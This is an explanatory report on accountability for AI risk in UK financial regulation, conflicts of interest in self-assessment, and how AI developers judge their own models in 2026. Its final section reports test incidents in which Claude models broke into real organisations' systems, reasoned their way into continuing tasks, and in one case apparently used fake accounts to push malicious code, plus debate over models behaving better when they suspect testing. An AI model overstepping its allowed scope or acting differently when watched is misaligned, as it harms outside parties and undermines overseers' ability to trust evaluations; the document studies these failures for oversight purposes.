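A board can give its full attention to one model release, but not to the dozens of decisions that an insurer's staff make every month about AI in claims, pricing, fraud checks, marketing and recruitment. Some people think companies like this are wrong to look for a single AI risk owner. They would make each executive answer for AI in the part of the business he or she already runs.

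Minard and Mellendorf (2026) argue in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* that one person can't own AI risk because the danger depends on what a system does, which data it uses and which business decisions rely on it. Their example is a chatbot that customer service deploys, data scientists train, engineers monitor and compliance staff govern. When such a system fails, they write, the cause is usually a handover that everyone assumed was someone else's job. They want companies to write down who decides about each type of risk and to settle in advance who can stop a system and on what grounds.

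Minard and Mellendorf's evidence is thin. It consists of remarks from financial executives at a webinar, one of whom said that the company had an AI committee but nobody who wanted to sign off on risk. That remark could just as easily support appointing a single owner. They give no figures on whether companies that divide the work have fewer failures. Both work for Crowe, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance.

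The scheme also divides responsibility for a single chatbot. The business unit answers for its performance and for whether the use is appropriate, the technology team for maintenance, the compliance team for fairness, and the risk team for tracking incidents. If an update makes the chatbot give some customers unfair advice, each department can argue that another is responsible. British financial regulation divides responsibility by business area instead. The executive who runs an area answers for what happens to its customers, whichever tools or suppliers it uses.

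### The 2013 inquiry

In 2012, after regulators caught banks rigging the LIBOR interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. Its 2013 report found that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures around the time of the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). (The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.) The commission particularly criticised the response to the collapse of the bank HBOS, where the regulator had punished only one executive.

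The commission concluded that people find it easy to disown a responsibility that is spread too thinly: "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It recommended new rules on the decisions and competence of banks' most senior people, but didn't want to weaken boards or stop executives from delegating.

The commission's diagnosis was an attack on shared responsibility, so the British regime is weak support for the slogan that everyone is accountable for AI. The regime covers many executives, but each answers alone for a separate area. Whether it suits AI depends on whether companies can divide AI as cleanly as they divide lending or claims.

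### How the regime works

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Suppose an insurer wants to use an AI tool to decide home insurance claims, and its head of claims is a senior manager under the regime.

The head of claims needed approval before starting the job. The insurer had to satisfy itself that the candidate was honest, competent and financially sound, and the regulators then had to agree. Regulators can also approve someone for a limited period or with conditions, so they could in theory require a new head of claims to take AI training. The PRA found in 2020 that regulators had used these options much less than expected.

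The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the manager answers for. The statement for the head of claims might cover all home and motor claims, including those handled by outside contractors. Some duties come with the post. The operations chief, for example, answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. Regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as the firm's approach to outsourcing and whistleblowing, and the firm must assign each one to a suitable senior manager.

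The firm then combines the statements in a management responsibilities map, which shows who answers for what and who reports to whom. Larger firms must give a senior manager overall responsibility for each of their activities, so the map shouldn't have gaps. Before anything goes wrong, it is supposed to settle the question Minard and Mellendorf worry about. Managers have good reason to read their statements closely, and Hodges and Crawford (2016), in *Strengthening accountability in banking*, advised them to reject any duty outside their real job or expertise.

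The conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their area effectively and keep it within the rules, delegate only to suitable people and supervise them, and tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear. Most other staff have a shorter set of rules about honesty, care and the treatment of customers. Each year, the firm must also certify that employees who could do serious harm but aren't senior managers are fit for their jobs. People who approve trading algorithms already need this certificate, which is the closest the regime comes to a specific rule about AI staff. The regime does not cover engineers at an outside supplier.

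### Reasonable steps and the burden of proof

If the insurer mishandles claims, the regulators can act against the head of claims personally. Under the statutory duty of responsibility, they have to prove four things:

- the person was a senior manager at the time
- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the breach happened in an area for which the manager was responsible
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing

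The FCA says it will compare a manager's conduct with that of a competent person in the same post at the same time, without the benefit of hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated to someone capable, and whether they followed up on warnings. A manager who falls short of this standard can be fined, publicly reprimanded, suspended or banned from the industry.

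Parliament's first version of the regime would have presumed a manager responsible once the regulator had shown a breach in the manager's area, unless the manager could prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this presumption before the regime started, and Hodges and Crawford describe the duty that replaced it. Supporters of the change thought it unfair to make people prove their innocence. Critics thought it would let bankers again excuse themselves by saying they hadn't known.

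The change matters more when the tool is hard to understand. If nobody can reconstruct why an AI system refused a claim, a regulator may struggle to show which step the manager should have taken. That uncertainty would have counted against the manager under the original presumption, but it now tends to count in the manager's favour, unless the regulator can show that it was unreasonable to use a tool nobody could check.

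### Pay and prison

Senior managers can also lose money without any action by a regulator. Banks must hold back part of a senior manager's bonus for years and can cut it if a risk turns out badly. At first the most senior bankers waited seven years for the final instalment, but regulators shortened the minimum period to four years in 2025. The deferral rules are separate from the Senior Managers Regime, though regulators intended the two to work together. In its evaluation, the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

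A deferral period has to be longer than the time the risk takes to appear. Four years is probably enough for a claims tool, whose mistakes would show up in complaints within months, but it may be too short for a lending model that has never been through a recession.

The harshest penalty is up to seven years in prison, which a senior manager of a bank can face for a reckless decision that causes the bank to fail, or for failing to prevent one. The manager must have known of the risk, and their conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect. The offence doesn't cover insurers, so our head of claims couldn't commit it. At a bank, it would be relevant only if an AI system helped cause a collapse, which a trading or lending system is far more likely to do than a chatbot.

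### Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and Ireland

Other countries have adopted the idea of naming executives and writing down their duties, but they attach different consequences.

| | Start | Who it covers | Consequences for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Senior Managers Regime | 2016 | Banks, then insurers and most other financial firms | Fines, bans, and prison for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail |
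| Australia: Banking Executive Accountability Regime | 2018 | Banks | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime | 2024 | Banks, then insurers and pension funds from 2025 | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
| Hong Kong: Managers-in-Charge | 2017 | Brokers, fund managers and other securities firms | No new penalties; makes it easier to use existing ones |
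| Singapore: Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct | 2021 | Most financial institutions | No new penalties; regulators consider compliance when they assess a firm |
| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime | 2024 | Banks, insurers and some investment firms | Fines and bans |

Ireland's version is closest to the British one, with statements of responsibilities, a map and a duty to take reasonable steps. Australia relies more on pay. Its current regime requires firms to hold back at least 40% of an accountable executive's bonus for four years, with an exemption for small amounts, and to cut it if the executive fails in his or her duties. The government considered large personal fines for such failures but left them out of the final law.

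Hong Kong's securities regulator requires each firm to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including information technology and risk management. Singapore relies on guidelines and lets firms choose how to meet them, which costs less but gives the regulator less to enforce. All these regulators expect a firm to identify an executive responsible for technology, and none began with a separate role for AI.

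### Why Britain has no senior manager for AI

British regulators consulted on three ways to make senior managers accountable for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. They could require firms to give a senior manager a prescribed responsibility for AI, have firms add AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or explain how the duty to take reasonable steps applies to AI. Firms replied that the existing rules were enough, and the regulators agreed, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a blog post from a recruitment company. The regulators repeated that position to Parliament during its recent inquiry into AI in finance.

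In its 2020 evaluation, before the current generation of AI, the PRA said it preferred to use existing responsibilities wherever possible so that the list would not keep growing. It noted that it had already issued separate guidance for algorithmic trading and cryptocurrency assets. A dedicated AI post could also give other executives an excuse. The head of claims, for example, could call a bad refusal the AI executive's problem.

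So several people answer for the insurer's claims tool. Addleshaw Goddard expects that at many firms regulators will look first to the operations chief, who normally runs the technology. The chief risk officer sets the firm's limits and oversees its controls, and the head of claims answers for what happens to claimants. The law firm doubts that any of these managers could escape responsibility by pointing to the other two. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA considers senior managers responsible even for systems the firm outsources, so buying the tool from a supplier doesn't protect them either.

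The arrangement works well for a tool that one department uses. Now suppose the same supplier's model also answers complaints and helps set prices, and the supplier updates it overnight. The heads of claims, complaints and pricing each notice a few strange results, but not enough to be alarmed, and each assumes that the operations chief is dealing with the supplier. The operations chief sees no problem either, because the system is still running and only its answers have got worse.

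The regime can handle this if somebody's statement covers shared models, and banks already have a partial answer. Under model risk principles that the Bank of England issued in 2023, a bank should identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. The principles apply to any technology, but the Bank deliberately included points relevant to AI, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's legal news site, Regulation Tomorrow. The arrangement resembles Schuett's split between the executives who own risks and an officer who answers for the process. It also weakens the claim that no one person can be in charge of AI, because one person can at least be responsible for spotting problems that cross departments.

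Another weakness is that a firm can spread responsibility for AI among four people without having to justify the choice. The FCA discourages firms from giving a prescribed responsibility to several managers jointly, but the regulators decided not to make AI a prescribed responsibility. That freedom may be one reason why most firms in the 2024 survey named three or more accountable people or bodies.

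Dividing ownership by area suits an insurer much better than it suits the developer whose model scored 57% against a threshold of 60%. The developer's heads of research, security, product and legal affairs would each answer for part of the work, but a launch doesn't fall naturally within any one of their areas. A map like the British one would help only if the company wrote "approves the release of new models" into one executive's statement, and that executive would then be the single risk owner for that decision.

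### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee had received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. It concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI and accused them of taking a "wait and see" approach (Reuters, 2026).

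The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on personal accountability by the end of 2026, covering how well managers should understand the AI they oversee and how much assurance they need before relying on it. Witnesses had said that some senior managers struggled to judge the risk to consumers because the tools were complex and opaque, and that uncertainty about personal liability might be putting firms off useful tools. Stricter guidance would help with the first problem but might make the second worse, so the two need different remedies.

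The Bank of England rejected the "wait and see" charge in its reply, which the committee published in April, and pointed to its model risk principles and its monitoring of firms. The Treasury argued that existing rules already required firms to manage technology risks. The FCA said its 2024 update on AI had explained how the Senior Managers Regime applies. These replies show that the rules cover AI, which the committee hadn't really disputed. The committee had complained that a manager who reads the rules still can't tell how much testing is enough.

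### The Mills Review

The FCA had also asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to look further ahead. The resulting review, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), came out on 6 July and considered how AI could change services for ordinary customers by 2030. It drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers and on 140 written submissions. Kirk, Toms and colleagues, in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, summarise its five levels of autonomy, which look like this for the insurer's claims tool:

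| Level | Who does what | In the claims department |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps when asked | A claims handler asks the tool to summarise a file |
| Collaborator | People and AI plan and act together | Handler and tool work out the payment between them |
| Consultant | AI leads, a person guides | The tool runs the assessment and the handler steers it |
| Approver | AI prepares, a person signs off key steps | The tool drafts the decision and the handler approves it |
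| Observer | AI acts, a person monitors | The tool pays or refuses, and staff watch the results |

Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels and recommended no new senior manager post. No one who made a submission argued for changing the basic model. This is limited support for the model, because regulated firms have an interest in avoiding a new post that carries personal liability.

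At the last two levels, it is harder to work out which manager was responsible, and harder for that manager to show "meaningful human control" and reasonable steps. A model can drift, meaning that its results change over time as its inputs do, and its reasoning may be opaque. Human review may also be brief. A claims handler who approves 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The firm can truthfully say that a person approved every refusal, although the tool in effect made the decision.

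Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, warn that firms are unlikely to satisfy the regime by simply asserting that a person is involved. They advise firms to document what that person is expected to do, when they can step in and whom they should alert, and to update senior managers' statements of responsibilities as the tools become more autonomous. Mills suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps, along with better tools for testing AI before and after a firm starts using it, so that managers would have evidence to show.

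I find the review persuasive about where the difficulty lies, but it understates the problem because a firm can move from one level to the next without anyone deciding to. Handlers who start by checking each draft carefully will check less as they find fewer errors, and after a year the department may be operating at the Observer level while its documents still describe an Approver. Only someone who measures how often handlers overrule the tool would notice.

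### The October 2026 guidance

The FCA published its answer to the committee on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision of firms, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA kept its position that AI needs no rules of its own. Latham's lawyers advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and expect closer supervision.

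David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication did little to clarify what regulators expect. Other lawyers read it as a warning and expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If both readings are right, managers could face penalties under a standard that is still unclear to them, though lawyers who advise worried managers have some interest in raising that concern.

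The FCA has a reasonable defence. A fixed rule, such as a maximum error rate, would go out of date quickly and would not suit both a chatbot that gives opening hours and a tool that refuses insurance claims. Firms might also treat the number as a target and stop looking for problems once they met it. The PRA reported in 2020 that some people it consulted had similar doubts and worried that more guidance would stop senior managers from using their judgement.

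Examples help at the extremes. They can show a head of claims who has no record of testing that this is poor practice, but they give much less help to a manager who tested carefully, knows some risk remains and has to decide whether to go ahead. The FCA returned to the subject in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), about AI that carries out tasks by itself. It reminded firms that obligations remain with them and their senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), and set out expectations for technology companies.

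A bill before the House of Lords in July would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Regulators could then change the details more easily, including how statements of responsibilities deal with AI.

### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard wrote a hypothetical case that tests this arrangement. A senior manager approves an AI tool that makes decisions about customers. The tool did well in testing and made decisions much faster in a pilot. Advisers warn the manager that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody can yet overcome. The firm adds imperfect safeguards. Once the tool is in use, the average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and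 they suffer serious harm.

Suppose the insurer's claims tool handles 40,000 claims a year. About 38,000 people get the right answer four weeks sooner, and 2,000 are treated badly, some of whom may have a damaged roof and no money to repair it.

The duty of responsibility applies to the manager only if the firm has broken the rules, and the insurer probably has. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the advisers had warned of this type of failure. The insurer can't easily offset the harm with the faster payments, because they went to different people. It will also have to put things right for the 2,000, whether or not any manager was at fault.

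The harm also happened in the manager's area, so the case depends on whether the manager took reasonable steps. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager was not personally culpable, but thinks the point is debatable under the present rules. Under FCA guidance, relevant factors include whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. The manager approved the tool deliberately, but every approval is deliberate, so it makes more sense to ask whether the manager deliberately broke a rule or ignored a known harm, and on the facts given the manager did neither.

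I think the most important fact missing from the hypothetical is how the firm tested the tool. If the tool would fail 5% of the time, a pilot of 20 claims would show no failures about 36% of the time. A pilot of 60 claims would miss them only about 5% of the time, and a pilot of 200 would almost never miss them. If a tool "tested well" and then failed one customer in twenty, the pilot was probably too small, or its claims were easier than real ones, or nobody checked the decisions and people were impressed only by the speed. Otherwise, something changed after the launch. A competent head of claims could have prevented the first three problems without knowing anything about how the model works, by asking for a few hundred varied claims and having experienced handlers decide them separately.

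The manager may instead have learned of the 5% from the pilot and gone ahead. That would be hard to defend if the failures were serious and difficult to reverse. If most of the harm came from wrongful refusals, an obvious compromise was to let the tool pay straightforward claims by itself and send every proposed refusal to a person with enough time to examine it. This would have kept most of the gain in speed. A manager who had considered this and could explain why it wouldn't work would be in a much better position than one who hadn't considered it.

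The duty also covers stopping a breach once it has begun. At 40,000 claims a year, the tool causes about 167 bad decisions a month. If handlers rechecked 100 random decisions each month, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one bad decision in the first month. A manager who set up that check and then restricted the tool would have a strong defence, even though some customers had already suffered. Waiting for the annual review would let the total reach 2,000, and careful approval at the start would not excuse letting the errors continue for the next eleven months.

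Others may share the blame. If the supplier changed the model after the pilot, regulators would want to know why the operations chief had no arrangement to hear about updates and retest the model. If the risk team had approved a pilot of 20 claims, the chief risk officer would have to explain why that was enough. Having several responsible managers is useful here because the failure could have come from any of these areas, and a named manager is responsible for each. It becomes a problem only if each manager relied on another to check the decisions and none of their statements of responsibilities mentioned that task.

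So the manager was at fault if nobody compared the tool's decisions with good human ones before launch, or if nobody kept comparing them afterwards. Approving a tool that turned out to fail one customer in twenty was not a fault in itself. Managers don't need expertise in AI to meet this standard, which addresses much of the complaint that the tools are too opaque for them to oversee. The standard is harder to apply when nobody can tell for years whether a decision was good, as with a pension recommendation or a long-term loan.

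The case also shows how personal accountability could make managers too cautious. The 38,000 people who benefited are unlikely to thank the head of claims, while any of the 2,000 could complain to the regulator. A manager who rejected the tool would have left all 40,000 waiting a month, some with leaking ceilings, and would have faced no investigation. The reasonable steps test could correct part of this imbalance if regulators publicly cleared a manager who had tested a tool properly but still had a bad result.

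## What happens when the builder also judges the risk

The five candidates to own AI risk differ in how close they are to the people who build the system, which matters most when someone has to judge whether the system is safe. A research chief judges their own division's work, while a risk officer judges other people's. Someone has a conflict of interest when they should judge a question impartially but stand to gain from one of the answers. The research chief in the release case has one, because a score of 57% allows the launch and a score of 60% would delay it by two months.

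### How a conflict distorts judgement without dishonesty

Staff at AI developers commonly hold shares or options. Suppose the research chief holds $40 million in shares and expects a two-month delay to cut their value by 5%. Avoiding that delay by calling the model safe is then worth $2 million to the research chief. The evaluators who report to the chief probably hold shares too, so asking them for a second opinion doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

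An honest person can still act on that interest by checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Suppose the model's true score is 61%, and the four-point margin of error means that about 95% of test runs land within four points of it. A single run will score below 60% about 31% of the time. Suppose also that the team accepts any score below 60% but looks for faults in anything higher. Evaluations are messy enough that it will usually find one, such as a grading error or a task that the model saw in training, and rerun the test. If the team allows itself two reruns, the chance of ending with a score below 60% rises to 67%, even though each rerun had a genuine reason and nobody reported a false number.

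The choice of tests matters even earlier. If nobody tests the model with a search tool, nobody will find out that it plans laboratory work better with one, and the missing test won't show up as a failure in the results.

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change its limits. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. There are respectable arguments for both changes. A limit that nobody can measure well makes a poor rule, and a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the people who weighed those arguments were the ones the old limits might have delayed, and no regulator had to approve the changes.

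### Auditors who believed their own figures

Accountants have long had this problem, because companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment on it in the Harvard Business Review in 2002. Students read the same file about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did, but they might only have been showing loyalty to their clients. So the researchers asked the auditors for their private opinions and offered a reward for coming close to the value that impartial experts would give. The sellers' auditors still gave valuations about 30% higher.

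Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, also found that participants' public statements agreed with their private judgments. They concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

Students in a role-play don't risk losing a licence, so the 2002 article also covered 139 working auditors, who judged several sets of accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside party. On real audits, auditors can be sued, which should make them more careful than the participants were. But they also depend on the client's fees for years, which is a much stronger incentive to accept the accounts than an imaginary contract.

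In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the gradual way a conflict of interest compromises professionals. They often don't know how far it has compromised them, partly because each concession is small and resembles the last.

If people don't notice the bias, some obvious remedies will fail. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, the 2002 article claims that a little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, that people can't correct for bias even when they try, and that an auditor who has to disclose a conflict may become more biased. The three researchers also doubted that penalties would help, because the threat of punishment works on people who know they are doing wrong. That seems too pessimistic about AI developers, because a research chief who fears a penalty can't will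 the bias away but can give the decision about a rerun to somebody who owns no shares.

### Who picks the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit from auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial with 473 plants, in which the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system.

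Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same chimneys and pipes again, in what the researchers called a backcheck. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

Auditors working under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Backchecks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. In response, plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

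Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't chosen them. Their skill and equipment were the same in both groups, so lack of expertise can't explain the false readings.

The researchers changed several things together, so we can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the backchecks. Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate, which makes the Gujarat trial a poor guide to the unconscious slant that the accounting experiments found. The trial is closer to AI than accountancy is in one respect, because an outsider can rerun a model evaluation, much as the engineers could go back to a chimney, while nobody can rerun a company's financial year.

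### Columbia and the programme's own margins

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing. NASA's design rules didn't allow foam to come off, but it had done so on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to see it as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket. Managers decided not to class this as an "in-flight anomaly", a label that would normally have required them to resolve the problem before flying again, and NASA launched another shuttle and then Columbia.

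The same managers had a deadline of 19 February 2004 for building the core of the space station, and NASA had distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the damaged wing, and managers rejected the requests or let them lapse.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation had many of the same weaknesses as before the Challenger accident in 1986, though it had expected to find a vigorous one. The commission that investigated Challenger had described a "silent safety" system that lacked money, independence and authority, and much of this had returned. The shuttle had 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

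Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board wanted a separate technical engineering authority, and Spaceflight Now published its proposed powers. The authority would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, so the programme could not cut its budget, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also asked NASA for a detailed plan before the next flight and annual reports to Congress afterwards.

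NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer in early 2005 and gave named engineers the power to approve or refuse departures from the standards. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved this authority to the engineering and safety chiefs at each NASA centre, who could take a disagreement past the programme manager, as far as the administrator.

The new arrangement faced a hard case in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of the tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station. Discovery flew safely in July. The head of the agency had to hear the objectors' reasons and overrule them openly, whereas in 2003 the engineers' doubts had never reached the head of the agency.

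The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the technical authority worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-thirds chance of completing another 22 safely without any reform. After Columbia, NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

### Boeing's engineers as the government's judges

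The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers do part of the certifying. Boeing employees called authorised representatives approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had a financial reason not to draw attention to the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to need simulator training for pilots, and a regulator worried about MCAS might have required that training.

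The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers about the session, and had no duty to, according to the aviation magazine BJT's account of the findings. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

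The regulator also performed badly. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). So the MAX is evidence against letting builders certify themselves and against a regulator that relies on the builder for most of what it knows.

Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it deserves some caution. But in the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021), the chairs said that the Transportation Department's Inspector General had reached matching conclusions. Congress had already changed the law in December 2020. The new law kept delegation, but it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, requires the FAA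 to approve the individual representatives, and sets penalties for managers who interfere with them.

Columbia and the 737 MAX are well known because people died. Investigators don't write long reports on programmes that judged their own margins correctly for thirty years, so these two cases can show how self-judgement fails but not how often.

### Developers judging their own models in 2026

Anthropic faces a version of the release case whenever it tests a model against its biology thresholds. In May 2025 it added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached one, a cautious decision that a worried outsider would have wanted. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such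 tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. An outsider working from the company's published account can find a flaw in its reasoning, but can't tell whether it ran a test badly or left one out.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report can be compared more precisely on another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, read both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

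METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, because it matched its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. A one-page summary headed "below threshold" would leave out the same information for a board considering a score of 57%.

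METR wrote that review as part of an 11-week assessment of the acceleration itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal performance data, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but even with this good access, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

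Readers can't check METR's work in detail either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason, but it means readers have to take METR's word for a good deal. METR does have much less to gain from the answer than Anthropic does.

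Anthropic substantially revised its account of its own security incidents within six weeks. On 30 July 2026 it reported finding three incidents, in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after an outside partner's misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. It described these as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading, saying that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with the task. It conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

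The July reading was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, since it put most of the blame on a faulty environment. The company attributed this reading to haste, which is plausible because it wanted to disclose quickly. It also deserves credit for correcting itself in public, with evidence from its training data and the models' internal activity that few outsiders could have obtained. But its first search had missed a fourth incident. Gathering transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, was enough to uncover it, before METR had judged anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

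The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings the same day, 23 October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic had built the model and the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so each had some reason to stress the other's part in what happened.

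Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. A developer would prefer the first explanation. In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues urge evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks the situation is simulated.

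UK AISI said its own testing supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had given its model. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a practice company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute ran the models with their safeguards off and no defenders on the network, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what a customer can get them to do. But OpenAI's rating was more severe than the company would have liked, and a finding against one's own interest needs the least checking. The agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI would be equally reliable when it concludes that a model is safe.

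What each judge could see varied a great deal:

| Subject | The company's own staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of Anthropic's research | All internal data and unreleased models | METR had internal data, surveys and interviews, without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |
| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend | The evidence behind the assessment | METR had only Anthropic's internal report |
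| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Transcripts, training data and the models' internal activity | METR's September agreement covers transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information |
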